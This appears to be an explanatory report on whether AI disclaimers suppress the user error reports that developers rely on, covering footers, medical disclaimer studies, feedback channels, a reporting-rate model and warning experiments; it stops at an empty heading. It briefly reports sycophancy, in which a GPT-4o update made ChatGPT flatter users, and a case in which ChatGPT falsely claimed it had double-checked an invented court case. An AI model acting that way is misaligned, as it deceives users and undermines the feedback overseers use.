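# Do AI Disclaimers Reduce the Error Reports That Deployed Systems Need?

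## What AI disclaimers are and how an error becomes a report

An AI disclaimer is a notice in which the maker or operator of an AI product warns users that its output may be wrong. It is usually a short line under a chat window, such as "AI can make mistakes". Companies that use disclaimers also rely in part on users to tell them about failures, since no test before release covers everything people will ask. An error report is a message that a user deliberately sends about a failure, whether by clicking a thumbs-down button or writing a complaint. The question is whether disclaimers make people less likely to send error reports, and whether developers then learn later, or never, that a product is failing.

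Suppose a chatbot gives a traveller the time of the last train from an old timetable. The traveller knows the timetable has changed, sees the line "AI can make mistakes" under the answer, and looks up the right time elsewhere without reporting the error. Perhaps the traveller wouldn't have reported it without the disclaimer either, since hardly anyone writes to a company about a train time. Or perhaps the disclaimer discouraged a report because the company had already admitted that the chatbot can make mistakes. The company receives no report in either case, which is a large part of why it is hard to tell whether disclaimers reduce reporting.

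### The notices in use

The most familiar notice is the standing footer, which appears below every answer. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes the footer for Google's chatbot Gemini as "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." For AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, the help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* gives the wording "AI responses may include mistakes". Further down the page, Google writes more bluntly that the summaries "can and will make mistakes". Google has also tested a bigger notice, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) describes as including the words "Double-check important information", advice to look in more than one place, and a "Learn more" button.

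Designers add footers mainly to reduce over-reliance, the habit of accepting wrong output. In January 2026 ngrato, a contributor to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, asked in *Disclaimer* for an "Assistant can make mistakes" line so that users would know the model is not perfect. In *Hugging Chat*, a page of design guidance, Microsoft says that another chatbot's footer, "Generated content may be inaccurate or false", is meant to reduce over-reliance. Microsoft also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them on real users. Neither page mentions error reports. Where footers include an instruction, it is to check the output, and whether people do so is a separate empirical question.

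A footer is also the same under every answer, right or wrong. The programmer Simon Willison complained about this kind of vagueness in 2023, when ChatGPT's footer warned of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He called that a massive understatement because ChatGPT would also generate text defending its fabrications, such as a claim he quoted that it had double-checked a court case that did not exist.

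Other notices appear when a person opens an account. On its early sign-up screen for ChatGPT, which *Appendix 2* reproduces, OpenAI called the product a "free research preview" and warned that it might "occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information". OpenAI also stated there that its goal was "to get external feedback" to improve its systems and make them safer. New users therefore saw the warning and the request for feedback together, and could have read the warning as a reason to report errors.

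The legal documents that come with an account have a different tone. Microsoft's terms for Copilot, last updated in October 2025, describe it as "for entertainment purposes only", according to TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*. OpenAI's privacy policy states that ChatGPT predicts likely next words, which "may not be the most factually accurate". ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer*, an entry in an archive of company policies, records this wording as of March 2026.

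Topic warnings cover subjects where a wrong answer can do serious damage. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users not to rely on Gemini for "medical, legal, financial or other professional advice". OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* (2026) says that ChatGPT "is not a licensed professional" and sends people with important decisions to a qualified expert. These warnings also protect the company, and may do so even if few users read them. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) treats OpenAI's October 2025 rewording of its legal and medical policies as part of an effort to limit its liability, and points out that ChatGPT kept drafting contracts for anyone who asked.

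An "experimental" or "beta" label marks a whole product as unfinished. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, lists its browser, spreadsheet and slides agents as "beta products" in *System Prompts*. Google runs "AI in Search", its testbed for new search features, under the name Labs, and users can switch it off. Google calls AI Overviews a core feature, and users can't switch them off, but the warning about mistakes still applies to them, so a disclaimer can remain after an experiment ends.

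All of these differ from a hedge, which is wording inside an answer that expresses doubt about that particular answer, such as "I am not sure". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says it is better for a model to indicate uncertainty than to give confident information that may be wrong. At the extreme, a model declines to answer at all. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, with almost as many right answers (22% against 24%).

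Unlike a footer, a hedge can show users which answers to doubt. But this works only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong, and OpenAI cautions in *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* that "Confidence isn't reliability".

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots can also write a topic warning into the answer itself ("I am an AI and not a doctor"), and there is evidence that this practice faded as models improved. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 patient questions. The questions came from common internet searches and covered symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. The study also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, with prompts such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" The researchers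 gave each item to each model three times and searched the answers for disclaimers by pattern matching and by hand.

The share of text answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, included none. On images, models with more accurate diagnoses tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025, according to Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*. The trade press took the study as a sign that chatbots had almost stopped warning patients.

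The data don't fully support that reading. The team ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the "years" are the models' release years, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model for 2022. The figure for images is harder to accept than the one for text. Sharma and colleagues give an average of 1.05% for 2025, but also report that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A plain average over the four 2025 models comes to about 10%, which is still a fall from 19.6% in 2023, but a much smaller one.

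The definition of a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues did count such referrals in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026). They sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025 and found that 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional, with more urgent advice for more urgent cases. GPT-4o rated the answers, in moderate to substantial agreement with two doctors. This evidence suggests that the models had mostly stopped stating their limits but were still sending people to the doctor.

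Later studies do not show disclaimers steadily disappearing either. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), on low back pain, reports health disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers but only 28% of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, reports that GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues had found that the same model's rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% to zero during 2024. Differences in prompts, model versions and what each team counted may explain some of the gap.

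None of this work covers standing footers. Sharma and colleagues and Reis and colleagues both accessed the models through the programming interfaces that developers use, which have no footer. A person who asks ChatGPT or Gemini about a rash may get an answer without any medical disclaimer and still have the general notice on the screen.

AI models still make the errors that disclaimers warn about. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question, not how often it is wrong across all questions. If a model did not know the answers to 30 out of 100 questions, a rate of 59% would mean that it answered about 18 of them wrongly and declined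 to answer the other 12.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* is a better guide to how often ordinary answers contain errors, though it covers older models. In that chart, 4.8% of answers from gpt-5-thinking contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 11.6% from gpt-5-main and 20.6% from the earlier GPT-4o.

### Where reports go and what developers do with them

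The nearest channel is the thumbs-down button. To explain what went wrong in an AI Overview, a user clicks the thumbs-down icon, then "Report a problem", picks a category, optionally types details, and clicks "Submit". This is a fair amount of work for a minor error such as a wrong train time. Google receives the comment, the latest search query and its results. OpenAI asks users to flag unsafe or incorrect replies with the thumbs-down button or through its "report flow". Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* lists the thumbs-down button and an email address.

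These companies want error reports, and they ask for them on the same help pages where they explain that their products make mistakes. Google's Gemini page tells users to click thumbs down if they see a hallucination, and Anthropic's page mentions the feedback button within a few paragraphs of its warning. But users have to open these pages to see the request. The footer that everyone sees has room for one instruction, which is currently to double-check the answer. It gives users no reason to press the feedback button, even though the button may be close to the answer.

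Some complaints go outside the company. In the United States, users can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. ConductAtlas says the FTC's remit includes AI services that sound authoritative while disclaiming accuracy in the fine print, so the disclaimer can be part of the complaint. Public incident databases collect cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. People also post odd answers on social media, where developers may see them. After mistakes in AI Overviews drew wide attention in May 2024, Google wrote in *AI Overviews* that its users had "never been shy about pointing out oddities or errors". Android Authority reported that the company was monitoring feedback and outside reports to remove summaries that broke its content policies.

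The quickest use of a report is to remove a bad answer, but developers also use reports to judge and improve later models. Google combines user feedback with the work of trained reviewers, who see the data without the user's account attached. It also uses data on how people interact with search, including what they search for. Implicit signals are evidence of failure from users' behaviour, such as a rephrased question or an angry follow-up, and users provide them without having to decide to report anything.

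OpenAI has described in more detail how it uses reports. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document that accompanied an August update of ChatGPT, includes a test set called "User Flagged Failures", made up of conversations with earlier models that users had flagged as containing factual errors, with identifying details removed. OpenAI runs a new model on these prompts, and a second model with web access looks for false claims in the answers. OpenAI then reports the share of claims that are false and the share of answers with at least one false claim. On this set, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two new models, made roughly 30% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from October, also has a section on performance in cases flagged by users.

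An error can therefore become part of this test for the next model only if a user flags it. OpenAI's two other test sets can still reveal errors that nobody reported. One contains prompts representative of real, fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, and the other contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that none of the three sets measures the error rate in everyday use, because it chose the prompts to be hard. The harm from losing some error reports depends on what the other sources of evidence miss.

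### From errors to reports

A simple formula separates the steps between a wrong answer and a report. Let N be the number of answers that a product gives in a day and e the share of them that are wrong. Let n be the noticing rate, the share of those errors that the user recognises as errors, and r the reporting rate, the share of noticed errors that the user reports. Then:

reports = N × e × n × r

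A product that gives 1,000,000 answers a day, 2% of them wrong, makes 20,000 errors a day. If users notice 30% of those errors, or 6,000, and report 1% of the ones they notice, the developer receives 60 reports. These numbers are illustrative. The 2% error rate is lower than either GPT-5 figure in OpenAI's chart, and the other values are round numbers chosen for simple arithmetic.

In this example, about one error in 333 leads to a report. In 14,000 of the other 19,940 cases, the user never noticed the error. In the remaining 5,940, including that of the traveller with the old timetable, the user noticed the error but did not report it.

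The formula uses averages, so it doesn't show how errors differ. A user may be far less able to notice a dangerous drug dose than a wrong train time, but far more likely to report it if they do. The formula also leaves out mistaken reports, in which someone marks a correct answer as wrong.

Different notices could act on different terms. A model that declines to answer when it does not know lowers e. A footer that gets people to check answers raises n. The main worry about disclaimers is that they lower r, because people who notice an error may not bother to report it if the company has already said there would be some. If a notice cut r from 1% to 0.5%, the 60 daily reports would fall to 30, but the same would happen if the model improved and e fell from 2% to 1%. A developer who looks only at the number of reports cannot tell whether users are reporting fewer of the errors they notice or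 the model is making fewer errors.

The total can also stay the same while both rates change. If a footer doubled n to 60% and halved r to 0.5%, the developer would still receive 60 reports a day, even though users who noticed an error were half as likely to report it. To detect that change, the developer would have to estimate e and n separately, for instance by checking a random sample of answers and asking the people who received them whether they had noticed anything wrong.

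## Three answers to the question and what each predicts

People disagree about whether disclaimers change the noticing rate or the reporting rate, and in which direction. Some arguments imply that disclaimers reduce error reports, some that they have little effect, and some that they can increase reports. Each answer draws on several authors, and partly on older work about consumers, legal disputes and product design, because most writing about AI disclaimers concerns trust or liability and hardly mentions error reports.

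### Disclaimers suppress reports

The simplest reason to expect fewer reports is that disclaimers lead users to expect errors. According to one theory in consumer research, people complain when a product does worse than they expected, and a disclaimer lowers that expectation. A wrong train time above the line "AI can make mistakes" looks like the product behaving as described, so it hardly seems worth reporting.

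*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes how this can happen even with serious harms. Shipyard workers who installed insulation once took for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted.

Felstiner and colleagues divide the path from a harm to a complaint into three steps. In "naming", a person recognises that an experience has injured them. In "blaming", they hold someone else at fault and believe that something might be done about it. In "claiming", they take the grievance to whoever they think is responsible and ask for a remedy. Naming corresponds roughly to the noticing rate n. The other two steps make up the reporting rate r = b × c, where b is the share of noticed errors for which users blame the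 company and c is the share of those that they report.

Suppose users blame the company for half the errors they notice (b = 50%) and report 2% of those, so r is 1%. A notice that cut b to 25% would halve r, even if users still reported 2% of the errors they blamed on the company. This calculation leaves out some reports, because someone can click thumbs-down to be helpful without blaming anybody.

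A disclaimer could lower b by passing responsibility to the user. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies how people interact with AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the best-known version of this argument in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*. He said companies hope that people will use chatbots responsibly, but if a company leaves the judging to its users, "you basically free yourself of the obligation to provide the correct advice". He was criticising companies for dropping medical disclaimers, but the argument also applies to a footer like Gemini's "double-check it", which openly leaves the user to judge the answer.

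Others have made this complaint about the notices themselves. The economist Joshua Gans, in *What is the optimal level of hallucination*, translates the usual disclaimer as "don't blame us if this isn't reliable". After OpenAI reworded its policy on legal and medical advice in October 2025, Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*, summed up the message as "ChatGPT gave you bad medical advice? That's on you". Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, responded to the wider reaction by saying that the terms had not changed and that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice.

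The contracts support the critics' reading. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), which analyzes the terms of generative AI services, reports that every provider it covers makes users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs comply with the provider's rules, and that none accepts liability for those outputs. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes Anthropic's terms, under which people use its services "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK".

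But the notice will suppress reports only if users agree that the fault was partly theirs, and a company can disclaim responsibility without persuading them of that. Muldowney and Bender responded to OpenAI's wording by complaining in public, and an ordinary user who feels dismissed might do the same.

People sometimes do blame the user for trusting an AI's output despite a disclaimer. In 2023 a lawyer filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and many people argued that he should have read the warning on the screen, as Willison recounts in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*. A user who blames themselves in the same way has a reason not to report the error.

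Don Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* gives an example of how completely users can fail to report a problem. A large computer company asked Norman to evaluate a new product on which pressing Return instead of Enter, or the reverse, could destroy the last few minutes of work. Norman kept making this mistake and told the designer, who replied that nobody else had complained, although employees had been using the system for months. Norman and the designer then asked the employees, who said they made the mistake a lot.

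The company had encouraged these employees to report every problem, and they did so when the system stopped working or behaved strangely. But when they confused the two keys, "they blamed themselves", because they had been told what to do. A chatbot user who was advised to double-check and didn't is in a similar position. However, the employees had pressed the wrong key themselves, while a chatbot's false statement is plainly the chatbot's error. Self-blame therefore seems more likely in someone who has already acted on a wrong answer, and perhaps missed a train, than in someone who spots the error at once.

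Users may also take a disclaimer to mean that the company already knows about the errors. This argument has no particular proponent. Reporting an error seems worthwhile if the company will learn something new from it, and the company has already said that its product makes mistakes. It may know that some train times are wrong without knowing which ones, but a user in a hurry may not draw that distinction.

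If this answer is right, r should fall when people see a disclaimer. The noticing rate should stay about the same or fall slightly, since Felstiner and colleagues argue that people who blame themselves are also less likely to see an experience as injurious. The fall in r should be largest for ordinary factual errors, which the notice covers, and smallest for bizarre or alarming behaviour that nobody would call a mistake.

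### Disclaimers change little

A disclaimer can't discourage users from reporting errors if they don't read it. The classic argument that people don't read disclaimers comes from trademark law, where a disclaimer states that a product has no connection with a better-known brand. *Can Disclaimers of Affiliation Dispel Trademark Confusion?* (Beebe, Germano and Steckel, 2026) traces the argument to a 1986 article by Jacob Jacoby and Robert Raskopf, subtitled "More Trouble Than They Are Worth". Their evidence came from football jerseys with the words "Not authorized or sponsored by the N.F.L." sewn into the neckline. They argued that consumers tend not to notice such disclaimers, and that those who do notice them tend not to read them or pay attention to what they say. American courts took up the argument in 1987 and have mostly distrusted disclaimers since.

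Jacoby later argued, with Maureen Morrin, that better placement would not be enough, because people may decide that a disclaimer is irrelevant to their goals and ignore it "no matter how prominent the disclaimer or how often it is repeated". Just as a shopper who wants a shirt doesn't much care who licensed it, a traveller who wants a train time may not much care that language models can make mistakes.

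AI footers are also repetitive, and someone who sees the same line under hundreds of answers, most of them fine, may stop paying attention to it (habituation). In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute advise designers to avoid "vague, repeated warnings", though they allow that new users may need more reminders. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) calls for warnings tied to specific claims and proportionate to the risk, arguing that "static disclaimers are not enough".

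*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) likewise cautions organisations against assuming that people will check an answer just because they have seen a warning. These writers worry that footers fail to protect users. If that is because footers have little effect on what users do, footers are also unlikely to suppress error reports.

Gans offers another reason to expect little change: most people already know that language models are unreliable, so a footer saying so adds nothing to their expectations. This argument doesn't quite rule out suppression, though. People may be reporting fewer errors because of what they have heard about AI in general, in which case removing the footer wouldn't bring the reports back.

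Beebe and colleagues criticize Jacoby's view of disclaimers, pointing out that he and his co-authors worked before online shopping, when a disclaimer had to fit on a label or in a brochure. A website can show a notice prominently, repeat it at checkout and make people click to confirm that they have read it. So people may read a sign-up screen that stops them until they click "Next", even if they don't read footers.

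This answer also covers the other things that stop people from reporting. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, describe the channels for reporting AI flaws as "difficult to discover and onerous to complete". They are writing mainly about researchers, who may have to send the same report to several companies on different forms. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between academics and eBay, describe smaller obstacles for ordinary users. Some feedback buttons appear only when the user hovers over an answer or presses and holds it, and some labels say just "Report", without explaining what to report.

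Bad reporting channels alone do not show that disclaimers are harmless, because a disclaimer could still halve r even if hidden buttons already keep it very low. The argument must also assume that disclaimers don't deter the people who still report. This is plausible, since anyone who finds a hidden button and fills in a form must be fairly determined and is unlikely to be put off by a line of grey text.

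If this answer is right, n and r should be about the same with or without a footer, while a more visible report button or a shorter form should raise r. Any effect of the footer should show up mainly among new users, or just after a company changes the wording.

### Disclaimers can raise reports

Nobody can report an error that they haven't noticed. Imagine a second traveller who doesn't know that the timetable has changed. Without a disclaimer, this traveller goes to the station and misses the train, perhaps without ever connecting this with the chatbot. With a disclaimer, they might check the railway's website first, find the error and be able to report it.

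Pataranutaporn argues for this first step in an interview about health answers in Google's AI Overviews, reproduced in MIT Media Lab's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. He calls disclaimers "a crucial intervention point". He says they "disrupt this automatic trust" and get people to engage more critically with what they read. His remarks therefore support both a rise in n and the argument about shifted responsibility, which are compatible because a notice can make someone more alert and also leave them feeling that the checking was their job.

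A disclaimer can also include an invitation to report, which affects r directly. OpenAI's early sign-up screens for ChatGPT did this. One screen warned of incorrect information, and a later one, reproduced in *Appendix 2*, was headed "We'd love your feedback!" There OpenAI asked users to "Let us know if a particular response was good or unhelpful" and directed them to a Discord server.

Kelley and colleagues similarly advise companies to use notices inside a product to remind users that they can give feedback and that feedback helps improve AI. One of their sample notices warns that a feature in its early stages may give "unexpected or inaccurate" results, then adds, "Help improve it by giving feedback." They surveyed people about which words in such notices they liked or found helpful, but did not measure whether anyone who read the notices then sent feedback.

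Felstiner and colleagues mention people who seek out grievances against themselves, such as a shopkeeper who asks customers for complaints or an employer who puts up an anonymous suggestion box. Such an invitation contradicts the idea that the company already knows about a problem or doesn't want to hear about it. Gans describes a version of this at his own company, whose AI course assistant, All Day TA, answers students' questions from a professor's teaching material. The company could not promise that the assistant would never make things up, so it stated its aims, let professors decide whether to accept the small risk, and built an easy way for them to correct mistakes. But professors have a strong reason to make corrections because the errors reach their own students, while someone who asks a chatbot about a train has much less to gain from reporting an error.

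A company could also invite feedback without warning about mistakes. If it printed "Help improve this app by leaving feedback" and reports went up, the increase would not be due to a disclaimer. An experiment to test this answer would need to show some people only the warning, some only the invitation, and some both.

Under this answer, today's footers, which ask people to check but not to report, should raise n and leave r unchanged. If the footers also invited people to report errors, r should rise too.

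### When more noticing outweighs less reporting

A disclaimer can raise the number of errors users notice (n) while lowering the share of those errors they report (r). A user who checks an answer elsewhere and finds the right one has solved their problem, and may see no point in returning to the chatbot to report the error. Whether the developer gets more or fewer reports depends on the size of each change.

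Reports equal N × e × n × r. Suppose the disclaimer changes neither the number of answers, N, nor the share of them that are wrong, e. Write n₁ and r₁ for the two rates without the disclaimer, and n₂ and r₂ for the rates with it. Reports fall only if

n₂ × r₂ < n₁ × r₁, or equivalently r₂ / r₁ < n₁ / n₂

Reports fall only if r shrinks by a larger factor than n grows. If n rises from 30% to 45%, for example, n₁ / n₂ is two-thirds, so r must drop by more than a third. The table applies this to the earlier example of 20,000 errors a day. All the rates are illustrative.

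| Case | n | r | Errors noticed | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 30% | 1% | 6,000 | 60 |
| Users report less | 30% | 0.5% | 6,000 | 30 |
| Users ignore the notice | 30% | 1% | 6,000 | 60 |
| Users check more | 45% | 1% | 9,000 | 90 |
| Users check more and accept an invitation to report | 45% | 1.5% | 9,000 | 135 |
| Users check more but report less, at break-even | 45% | 0.67% | 9,000 | 60 |

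The developer gets 60 reports both when users ignore the notice and at break-even, but at break-even users catch 3,000 more wrong answers a day. A disclaimer can therefore help users without making the developer better informed.

The starting level of n also matters, because n cannot exceed 100%. If users notice 30% of errors, more checking could multiply that by at most 3.3, which would make up for a 70% fall in r. If they already notice 80%, it could multiply that by at most 1.25, and any fall in r of more than 20% would mean fewer reports. Disclaimers are therefore more likely to reduce reports of obvious errors, which users mostly notice already, than reports of subtle ones.

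The value of r can fall even if the disclaimer discourages nobody from reporting. Suppose users still report 1% of the 6,000 errors they would have noticed anyway, but only 0.2% of the 3,000 more they find by checking, perhaps because those are minor. The developer then receives 66 reports instead of 60, but r falls from 1% to 0.73%. To find out whether disclaimers suppress reports, a researcher would have to compare how often people report the same errors with and without the disclaimer.

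The number of answers, N, will not always stay fixed either. Pataranutaporn suspects that companies drop disclaimers partly to increase usage. If dropping them does have that effect, adding one would reduce the number of answers, and therefore the number of reports, even if users treated the errors they saw no differently.

### Whether developers need user reports

A separate dispute concerns how much any of this matters. Frik and colleagues argue that user feedback is a cheap and scalable way to monitor a system after release, because users are always present, while audits and risk assessments are too slow, complex and expensive to run continuously. Longpre and colleagues add that developers can't find every critical flaw themselves, especially when people use a system in settings the developers never considered. Outside reporters have knowledge that developers lack and are independent of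 the company.

The case against relying on user reports is again pieced together here, not taken from a single source. Developers can also find failures through their own test sets, paid reviewers and implicit signals. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse relevant data throughout a system's life, and user reports are only one possible source of that data.

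User feedback can also mislead. In 2025 OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to Frik and colleagues, one cause OpenAI identified was a new training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Because a click records whether an answer pleased the user, a false answer can get a thumbs-up.

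That episode is a better argument against rewarding a model for approval than against reading complaints. A developer can check a report of a wrong train time against the timetable without training a model on the user's click. The episode does show that users are unlikely to report errors they enjoy, however many reports they send.

### The points in dispute

Suppression and extra checking both require users to notice the disclaimer, so neither effect can be large if users have stopped seeing footers. For n to rise, users must also check the answer after reading the notice.

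It is harder to know how people respond to an error after they have understood the warning. They may dismiss the error because the company warned them, blame themselves for not checking, or complain anyway. This is an empirical question, so opinions about who should bear the blame cannot settle it.

Other obstacles to reporting affect how much a company could gain by changing its disclaimer. If most people who want to report an error give up because they can't find the button or don't believe anyone will read the report, moving the button may increase reports more than rewording the disclaimer.

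How much lost reports matter depends on what they contain. If thirty people don't report an outdated timetable but thirty others do, the developer loses very little. A single lost report could matter far more if it described a dangerous drug dose that no test set covered and no reviewer sampled.

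## Whether users notice disclaimers and check answers because of them

A disclaimer raises the noticing rate, n, only if the user sees it, doubts the answer because of it, checks the answer against another source, and recognises the error. A traveller who follows the instruction to "double-check it" by opening the railway's website, but misreads the timetable, still doesn't know that the chatbot was wrong.

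Most experiments measure only the last step of this sequence. Researchers give people wrong advice from an AI, show some of them a warning, and count how often each group follows the advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a June 2026 review of such work, distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. Neither these studies nor the other experiments in this section count error reports, and they bear on n only indirectly.

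A person who distrusts everything the AI produces may reject wrong advice without noticing the error. The reverse also happens. In one study that the review covers, Liu and colleagues planted false statements in the answers that 77 people received while solving quizzes, summarising articles and planning trips. One habit of those who relied on the AI too much was accepting false statements despite hesitating over them. Their doubts were probably too vague to report.

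### A warning before the task

The best evidence that a general warning can work comes from three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and participants had to judge which colour was more common. In one version of the task, more dark cells meant that the patient was ill.

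A simulated AI labelled each of 60 pictures "positive" or "negative". It got ten wrong, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then classified another 25 pictures without the AI, including five of the kind it had got wrong.

The first experiment, with 175 university students, compared two ways of describing the AI's accuracy. One group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but got no help from the AI.

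The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
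| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI help | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the warning nearly halved the errors people adopted from the AI, and the overall difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = .005). In the third experiment, with the same warning, the difference while the AI was on shrank to three percentage points and was no longer significant. Both groups with AI help did far worse than the people working alone, who hardly ever got these pictures wrong.

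Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people once the AI was off, because warned participants then did not differ significantly from people who had never had AI help, while unwarned participants did. But warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly from each other either. Vicente and Matute also advise developers to stress an AI's error rate more than its accuracy, although the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly in the first experiment. The warning probably did some good, but how much is uncertain.

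In the second and third experiments combined, warned participants followed the wrong advice about 24% of the time and unwarned participants about 32%. If each rejection counts as a noticed error, n, the share of errors noticed, was roughly 76% with the warning and 68% without it. By the break-even formula, a warning with this effect would reduce error reports only if it also cut r by more than about a tenth. This margin is small partly because people noticed most of the errors even without the warning.

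Vicente and Matute also asked participants afterwards whether they had detected any errors in the AI's recommendations, which is a more direct measure of noticing. In the second experiment, 93% of the warned group said they had, against 81.6% of the unwarned group. In the third, the figures were 85% and 81%. These are percentages of participants, so someone who caught one wrong label out of ten counts the same as someone who caught all ten.

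People can also know that an AI makes errors without catching them. In the first experiment, participants who had read nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, but they also followed its wrong advice most often. Chatbot users may likewise know roughly how often the chatbot is wrong and still accept a wrong answer.

### A reminder in every answer

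Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested a disclaimer under more natural conditions, in a university database course in spring 2024. Of the 219 students enrolled, 199 completed a bonus assignment with access to a tutor built on GPT-4. In a 3×2 design, students first saw the tutor's full instructions, a summary of its goals, or an unrelated text. Independently, half the students had a tutor that ended each reply with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

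This reminder appeared inside the answer, but it is a disclaimer rather than a hedge because the researchers had instructed the tutor to add it to every answer, doubtful or not.

Students answered the first question alone, then could revise their answer after talking to the tutor. The question had five options, more than one of which could be right, and the tutor answered it poorly. On average, students lost 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising. They also became more confident in their answers, by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

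Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark, and those who didn't lost 0.14. If reminders had no effect, a difference this large would turn up about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold. Students with reminders also made fewer changes to their answers (1.04 against 1.26), but this difference could easily be chance. They wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words against 22, which Bo and colleagues suggest may reflect more careful questions. That difference was statistically significant, but message length was one of many outcomes they measured.

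Bo and colleagues recommend such reminders as a low-effort way to reduce over-reliance. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one question on which the tutor was mostly unhelpful. A student who distrusted everything the tutor wrote would have done well on that question but badly on one where the tutor was right.

A later experiment with the same lead author suggests that this problem is real. As *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises it, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems from the American law school admission test and on estimating numbers from images. A standing disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and leaving the final answer for the user to work out each reduced over-reliance in some settings. But none generally made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and in some conditions people became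 more confident after making bad decisions.

A warning that makes users more suspicious of every answer can lead them to report more correct answers as wrong. Suppose 20 out of 100 answers are wrong, and a user rejects 10 of those and 8 of the correct ones. After seeing a warning, the user rejects 14 wrong answers and 24 correct ones. The share of errors noticed has risen from 50% to 70%, but most of the rejected answers are now correct. If the user reported every rejected answer, the developer would have to sort 14 real errors from 24 false alarms.

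In the tissue experiments, by contrast, the warning did not make people reject good advice more often, probably because participants who doubted the advice could check it by looking at the picture of the cells again. Someone stuck on a hard logic problem has no such way to tell whether the AI is right.

### Warnings that made no difference

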